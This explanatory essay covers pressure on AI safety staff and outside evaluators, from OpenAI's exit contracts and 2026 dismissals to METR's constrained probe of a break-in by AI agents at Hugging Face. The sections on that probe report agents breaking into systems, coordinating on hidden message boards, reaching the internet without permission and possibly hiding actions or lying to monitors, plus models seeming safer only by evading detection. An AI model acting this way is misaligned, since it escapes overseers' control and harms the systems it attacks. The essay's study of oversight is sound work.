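Most public information about pressure on AI company employees concerns OpenAI. This doesn't prove that OpenAI treats its staff worse than its rivals do, because reporters have followed it more closely than any other AI company since it released ChatGPT in 2022. Its disputes with staff have been about contracts and dismissals, and the two sides usually disagree about what happened or why. Strangers have also threatened people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

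### Contracts that put earned pay at risk

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Employers in many industries ask departing staff to sign one in return for severance pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI went further by telling departing employees in its exit documents that they could lose their vested equity unless they signed a release containing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The release also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed.

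Departing employees normally keep their vested equity, whatever they say about the company, because they have already earned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He believed he was giving up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Threatening to take away departing employees' equity is much cheaper for a company than paying for their silence. Paying 100 employees $50,000 each would cost $5 million, while threatening to cancel their equity costs nothing if they all sign agreements to stay silent.

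When the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. They set up the company that held employees' equity, and they gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity or stop former employees from selling it. Altman may have signed them without noticing those passages. The clause could still have done harm even though OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, as in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model.

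Within about a week, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

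Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported a separate complaint about what employees could tell the government. Whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's past non-disclosure agreements and the company's efforts to fix them. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The commission does not appear to have announced any penalty.

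Members of Congress also pressed OpenAI. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) described a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, which also cited reports that the company had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date despite employees' concerns. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, other senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asked whether it followed those rules itself. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, asked for details of its whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

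### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) summarised their aim as letting researchers raise concerns, inside the company and in public, without fear of retaliation.

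The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprinted in full, asked companies to make four promises:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- to let employees criticise the company openly if they protect its trade secrets
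- not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

The promise about confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept. It applies when other ways of reporting have failed, and an employee whom the board has heard and overruled may decide that they have. Publishing details of a model's weaknesses could also help rivals or people who want to misuse it. The letter tried to limit this danger by saying employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that the promise would apply only until the company had a good anonymous process.

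OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, which included several board members. Neither gave employees a way to reach a regulator or an independent organisation without the company's involvement.

The signatures are slight evidence of fear. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left, while a current Google DeepMind employee signed openly. With so few people, this is only a hint that OpenAI's staff were more afraid, and some may have stayed anonymous just to avoid awkwardness with colleagues.

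### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI, in April 2024. He later said he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate, shared it with board members, and received a formal warning for doing so. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman in November 2023.

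OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had sent a document of safety ideas to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagrees with his description of its security.

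If colleagues often shared such documents and kept their jobs, OpenAI enforced the rule selectively. To find out, an investigator would have to compare this case with how OpenAI treated others who sent similar documents to outsiders, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Mowshowitz warned his readers that they had only one side of the story.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called absolutely false. She had earlier told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations. She worried about harm to users and doubted the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

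Outsiders are even less able to judge Beiermeister's case than Aschenbrenner's. An expert could read his document and decide whether it gave away a secret. The complaint against her concerns how she treated a colleague, and the evidence is likely to be private personnel records and witnesses' memories. Her opposition to the product is not evidence that the complaint was false, since someone can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague.

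### The dismissals of October 2026

News broke on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

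NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

The three have each described the reason they received.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
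|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating the break-in | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, had asked for its removal and opened the message by mistake |

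Korbak said he received his reason only verbally and without details, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said she told the executive about the email within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said it had acted after "a thorough investigation". Chan reported that the company also said its work depended on being able to trust its staff.

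An internal memo from an OpenAI research leader praised the fired researchers' contributions to safety. But the company did not say which policies they had broken, even when TechCrunch asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

On October 8 the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In it they denied leaking information to the press about how hard the company's newest model was to monitor. They also said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. If so, they could have broken a rule without realising it, or the company could have applied a rule that did not exist when they acted.

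### Was it retaliation?

All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or slowing AI development, and all three lost their jobs. As at Millstone, the unresolved dispute is over motive, in this case whether the researchers' concerns contributed to the decision to end their employment.

The public posts are weaker evidence of motive than they may seem. If one in ten of OpenAI's safety staff had posted such messages, the chance that three people picked at random had all done so would be one in a thousand. The chance would be one in eight if half had posted them, and about one in two if 80% had. Nobody outside the company knows the actual share. OpenAI also did not pick people at random, and staff who work closely with outside groups may be more likely both to speak publicly and to let something confidential slip.

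The timing of Korbak's firing also looks suspicious. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that on September 12 Altman called giving outside evaluators access like that of employees "a great idea". OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside evaluator or auditor. Two days later, the company fired Korbak, who had been a contact for one. The piece treats this as proof that AI companies can't police themselves, but a company could sincerely want to give evaluators more access and still insist that the information go through channels it controls.

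OpenAI may also have had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert, and fired them after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company worried about leaks might react harshly to any unexplained contact with outsiders, whether or not the employees had criticised it.

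Someone with access to OpenAI's records could settle much of this by comparing cases. If employees who had similar contacts with outsiders but had not raised concerns kept their jobs, that would point to retaliation. Earlier dismissals for the same conduct, whatever the employees' views on safety, would support the company. No outside reviewer has published such a comparison.

### Signal chats and questions from Congress

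According to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

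This discovery doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI had allowed Redwood to examine internal records of the break-in, so contact with Greenblatt was not improper in itself, but that permission would not have covered the design of new models. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and people who leak secrets use them too. Since the messages are gone, no one can use them to check whether the researchers leaked anything.

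The phone checks could discourage other employees even if the company was right about these three. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a witness is safer when the wrongdoer can't tell whether she reported anything. An employee who thinks the company may look at her phone loses that protection, and she may avoid legitimate conversations with evaluators because she can't be sure how an investigator would interpret them.

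Keeping the reasons vague is likely to have a similar effect. Suppose 100 employees regularly talk to outside safety groups and five of them share something they shouldn't. If the company explains exactly what is forbidden, those five need to change what they do, but if it says only that three people lost its trust, all 100 may cut back on these conversations. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details of a personnel case, but it could give its staff a clear rule without naming anyone.

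The three researchers say the chilling effect has already begun, and that talk about their dismissal has made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They may well have heard this from people still at the company, but they are in a dispute with OpenAI and no longer see what happens inside it. Better evidence would be a drop in internal safety reports, or in staff contact with evaluators, compared with the months before October.

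Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The company has no legal obligation to answer such a letter unless a committee issues a subpoena.

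The letter also cited reporting that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the employees had identified a real weakness.

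The letter does not say that anyone punished them. If nobody did, these overseers spoke up and had no effect, and a ban on retaliation would not have helped. Colleagues who learned what happened might stay silent next time because they expect managers to ignore them.

### Threats and attacks by strangers

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and police arrested him there. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of people who run or fund AI companies. Two days later, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun near the house. The second incident is weaker evidence of hostility towards AI, because a shot near a house reveals much less about motive than the document does.

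Altman was the target at the house, but a fire at the headquarters would have endangered everyone inside, including the people who check whether the company's models are safe. The man who entered Anthropic's lobby five days after the firebombing threatened an executive. In July, Ellis, Elinson and Li reported several threats against employees of both companies. In November 2025, OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after learning of a possible threat from a man involved in protests against AI. It advised them to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear clothes with the company's logo.

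No safety employee seems to have publicly named threats from strangers as a reason for leaving. That isn't strong evidence that threats have no effect, since an ordinary career move can follow a period of frightening calls, as Joe Gloria's did in Las Vegas. An AI safety researcher who moves to a university may never mention the threats that made the university more attractive. Moving from a safety team to a product team at the same company would not make her safer, so fear of attacks is more likely to push people out of AI companies than onto other teams. A researcher who left could still do useful research elsewhere, but would lose access to unreleased models.

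Violence could also affect what safety staff say, because some people who threaten AI companies share their fear that AI could kill everyone. After his house was firebombed, Altman reasonably asked people to tone down their rhetoric. But an employee who believes the danger is extreme might now hesitate to say so publicly, for fear of provoking an attack or being blamed for one. There is no good evidence yet on how many employees feel this way.

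### People who resigned in protest

Several safety researchers left in 2026 because they objected to what their employer or the industry was doing. The NPR report says the Hugging Face break-in contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. The break-in happened at a rival company, which suggests Coxon was reacting to the direction of the whole field, not to how Anthropic treated him. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

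In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither said their company had threatened or punished them.

Asking what would have kept each person in the job can help distinguish these departures from retaliation. Coxon would probably have left even with a guarantee that nobody would punish him, because his complaint was about the technology. Korbak would have stayed if OpenAI had not dismissed him. Robinson's case is less clear, because a "broken" culture could mean that managers punished people for bad news or that they listened politely and released the model anyway. Protection from retaliation would help only if managers were punishing people.

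Restrictions on speech can also lead employees to resign, even when no one has threatened them. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its own and the world's readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason. Leaving made him freer to speak, but OpenAI lost his advice, much as Google lost Geoffrey Hinton's when he left.

### No count of departures by cause

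No AI company publishes how many safety staff leave each year or why. The closest thing to a count for OpenAI came from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people giving up individually rather than being purged.

For comparison, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later, compared with 80% at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about five people a year, so a loss of 14 is far more than normal turnover would explain. But Kokotajlo's figure was one former employee's estimate of a loosely defined group. OpenAI had also shut down one of its main safety teams in May 2024, which could have led people to leave without any intimidation.

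A useful count would list safety staff at the beginning of the year and record what happened to each of them, with separate totals for resignations, dismissals, layoffs and transfers. Transfers matter, whatever the reason for them, because a company can lose an overseer who never appears in a list of departures. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a research project on AI reasoning. Altman said the new project was very important.

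Someone other than the employer would also have to ask people why they left, preferably several months later, because an employee in an exit interview may still want a reference or hope to sell her shares. The reasons people give publicly can also be misleading. Anyone who signed OpenAI's old exit documents promised not to criticise the company. If she said she was leaving to spend time with her family, that may have been true, but it was also one of the few reasons she could safely give.

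### What a survey of AI workers would need

There appears to be no representative survey of how many AI safety staff have held back a concern. Open letters are a poor substitute. The thousand or more people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing were willing to disagree with their industry's direction, but joining many colleagues in a general appeal is much safer than being the only person to report a fault in a particular model.

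A good survey is difficult mainly because only the companies have a full list of their staff, so outside researchers have to recruit people through contacts or social media. As in the surveys of election officials, the results could greatly understate or overstate how many employees have held back a concern, because those employees may be less or more likely than their colleagues to answer.

A company could survey its whole safety staff, but frightened employees would have little reason to trust it. Randomly changing some answers could help, because a recorded yes would not prove that an employee had said yes. For example, if all 200 safety staff were asked whether they had held back a concern, the system could change each no to a yes with a probability of 20%. If the true figure were 20%, the estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of it. Repeating the survey after a controversial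 dismissal would reveal a rise from 20% to 35%, but could easily miss one from 20% to 25%. For the survey to be credible, an outside organisation would have to run it and publish the results even when they embarrassed the company.

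## Pressure on outside evaluators and public officials who oversee AI

AI companies can't fire outside evaluators, but evaluators need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, read its internal records and publish much of what they learn. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and the public may never find out. Public officials face pressure from angry strangers and from governments, including their own.

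### Permission to look and permission to publish

In June 2026 METR published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR a version of the model with fewer restrictions and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

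An informal understanding protects an evaluator only while the company honours it, and the company would be most tempted to break it when a finding put a release at risk.

A company's review of an evaluator's report can remove useful evidence even if it leaves the conclusions unchanged. METR (2025) had advised OpenAI to set clear criteria for the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, so readers lost some of the evidence on whether OpenAI had acted on the advice.

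METR also designs its projects so that companies will agree to take part. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies shaped the process, including a "silent exit option". If companies can withdraw without anyone announcing it, the published results may look too good. For example, if five companies join a project and the one with the worst result withdraws, readers would see only the four better results and wouldn't know that a fifth company had taken part.

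Even a brave and honest evaluator may have reason to soften a report. Suppose it expects to do ten more investigations at a company and thinks that one harsh paragraph has a 10% chance of ending the relationship. Publishing the paragraph would then lose it one future investigation on average. If the public would learn more from that investigation than from the paragraph, leaving the paragraph out may be the right decision. But the same reasoning applies to later harsh paragraphs, so the evaluator could keep leaving them out.

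There appears to be no publicly known case of a frontier developer cutting off an evaluator because of its findings. This is weak evidence that evaluators feel free to criticise developers, because a threat can deter criticism without being carried out. OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but employees still signed exit agreements that put it at risk.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of an evaluator's dependence on access is the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself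 contributed. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

| | What the investigators could examine | What they could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, with almost all the data from July 7 onwards | Message boards that agents had used during training since May, and agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
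| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work | OpenAI's data systems, except through requests to staff |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved | The internal research model that accounted for about 95% |
| Subjects | The agents' behaviour and reasoning | How the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes |

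OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

The original plan allowed two days on site. When METR's investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the other thousand or so on the third visit. METR was grateful for the extra visits and said they greatly strengthened the report. But OpenAI didn't have to offer them, and without the last one METR would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts.

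Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that the model had lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

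OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. METR opened the public version with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The statement is a clever protection because METR could have qualified it to warn readers of an important omission, but it works only if the evaluator is willing to embarrass the company.

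METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its findings. There is no sign that OpenAI threatened anyone, so this was not intimidation, but it is the clearest evidence that dependence on access affects what AI evaluators publish.

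The limits also left it unclear whether an internal team at OpenAI had raised the alarm about what it saw and met indifference, or had said little. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that in late May the team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An outside investigator who could interview everyone involved might have found out what the team did, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope.

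### What Senator Blumenthal alleged

Fortune (2026) reported that critics quickly asked why the investigators had only six days and such a narrow remit. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, put similar questions to Sam Altman. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, given the investigators only one week of data and limited their other access. He added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether it had given them data about the German site.

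METR's account supports much of this. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the last seven, so "a single week" fairly describes what the investigators saw. OpenAI also chose the dates. However, the letter does not mention that OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked, or that it let them return.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of investigation this was. Blumenthal called it an independent audit. OpenAI called it an independent investigation of "model alignment issues" in a blog post, and a third-party assessment of the model's behaviour in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI's descriptions are narrower than "audit" and match what METR did. A reader who saw only the word "independent" could easily assume that METR had more control over the investigation than it did. METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI set the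 dates, supplied the evidence and controlled the release of confidential details. By contrast, when the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, it decides what to examine and has the legal power to demand records.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Blumenthal, who asked for answers by September 24. On September 10, a spokesperson responded to inquiries from two other senators by saying that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The statement did not address the terms of METR's access. Blumenthal is sponsoring a bill that he says would require companies to undergo independent audits.

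### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Three days after Blumenthal's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outside evaluators access inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitments.

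Evaluators had been asking for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had similarly said that a later model might seem better behaved only because it had become better at avoiding detection, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's systems to tell the difference.

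An evaluator who works on a company's premises with its equipment depends on the company more than other outside evaluators do. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to limit this dependence. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish the terms of their access.

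The arrangements so far meet only some of these conditions. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

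Having several evaluators should make it harder to punish one of them, because the others would notice if it disappeared. But if each examines a different subject, they can't confirm each other's findings, which leaves them in much the same position as the isolated witnesses in Pei and Strulovici's model. Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact in October 2026 matters beyond the company.

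Unlike Boeing's certification staff, METR has no regulator to back it, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. That month, California created systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certification could help the public judge which evaluators are competent, but it doesn't by itself give them access to a company's systems. A contract could do more by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and allowing the evaluator to announce if the company ends that access early.

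### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

People who criticise AI companies without asking for access can come under legal pressure instead. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, demanding documents or testimony. It issued the subpoenas in its legal case with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, though none of the groups was a party to the case.

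Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company sent the subpoenas to find out who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. One recipient, Encode, campaigns for AI legislation and had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Kwon said the brief raised legitimate questions, and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit.

A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home one evening in August 2025. Calvin said it demanded, among other things, private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and legislators were then considering. He said that Elon Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over the documents. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog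 group called the Midas Project, also denied receiving money from Musk. He said OpenAI had asked for records of his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. He later said that insurers had declined to cover the group because of the dispute.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, at least in Encode's case. Why it needed messages about a state bill, or the names of former employees who had spoken to a critic, is less clear. Former employees who fear that a lawsuit will reveal their names may stop talking, even if OpenAI wanted the names only to look for links to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great". No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

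The subpoenas didn't stop Calvin and Johnston from criticising the company, but responding to one takes a larger share of a small group's budget. A $50,000 legal bill would be 1% of the annual budget of a group that spends $5 million and 25% of the budget of one that spends $200,000. Nobody seems to have measured whether the recipients lost staff, or whether other groups toned down their criticism to avoid a subpoena.

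### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Anyone with an account can test a public AI product, but the company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. Safety researchers often need to make such attempts, and the company could respond by closing their accounts or suing them. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could closely reproduce frames from well-known films, and the company suspended his account.

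In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" for good-faith research. A company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they followed set rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws responsibly and protecting users' privacy. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, since people who want to misuse a model could pose as researchers. Researchers who lost their accounts could appeal. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

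AI companies offer some of the protections for researchers that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already gave some legal protection to people who reported security flaws, and OpenAI had extended this to some research on model safety. But Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrassed them had little assurance of protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the full 2024 proposal, which includes independent vetting of researchers and protection from account suspension.

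In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and account controls, which an exemption would not change.

A safe harbour would make outside testing less dependent on a company's goodwill. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". But a promise not to close testers' accounts helps only with models the public can use. METR could not have investigated the Hugging Face break-in with an ordinary account, because the main model was never on sale.

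### US visa bans on Europeans

On December 23, 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's main law on online platforms and its AI Act. The other four lead groups that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

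Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consulates to look more closely at applicants for skilled-worker visas who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. The instruction could affect many more people, including junior staff, than the ban on five prominent figures.

The restrictions were a declared policy, and the government says they are meant to defend free speech. They were also retaliation, since they penalised people for regulating or studying technology companies. The dispute was about online speech rather than the safety of advanced AI. But many of the companies that European AI regulators oversee have their headquarters in California, and an official who needs to go there may now be more reluctant to anger one of them. Nobody appears to have measured whether the restrictions led anyone to leave a regulator or research group,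 or to turn down a job at one.

### Threats over data centers

A count of local officials who left office after approving a data center would include both cases of clear intimidation, like the April 2026 shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home, and cases of ordinary politics, like the election defeats near St. Louis.

These officials decide whether a company can build on a site, not whether its models are safe, so the threats are only indirect evidence about AI oversight. They do show that anger about AI can lead to threats against part-time officials who have no guards and whose addresses are easy to find. Such officials may face more threats as governments regulate data centers more closely. For example, California's governor signed seven bills on data centers' energy and water use in September 2026, and each new rule gives someone a decision that others may want to influence. No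 one appears to keep a national count of threats over data centers or of the resignations that followed them.

### Departures from government AI institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. Also in February, news of planned job cuts at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised fears for the institute's staff. Many were still on probation and easy to dismiss because the institute was only a year old. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that put more weight on American competitiveness.

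Changes in government and policy explain most of this. Senior officials often leave when the other party takes power, and people who can test AI models can earn far more at the companies that build them. There is no public evidence that threats drove Kelly or her colleagues out. Job cuts can still have a chilling effect on the testers who remain.

Neither the US institute nor its British counterpart appears to publish figures on why staff leave. Even if they did, a small office would be hard to study. If 20% of a team of 30 normally leave each year, we would expect six departures, but chance alone could easily produce anything from two to ten, so even a year with ten departures might not indicate a problem.

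### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use technology they have bought.

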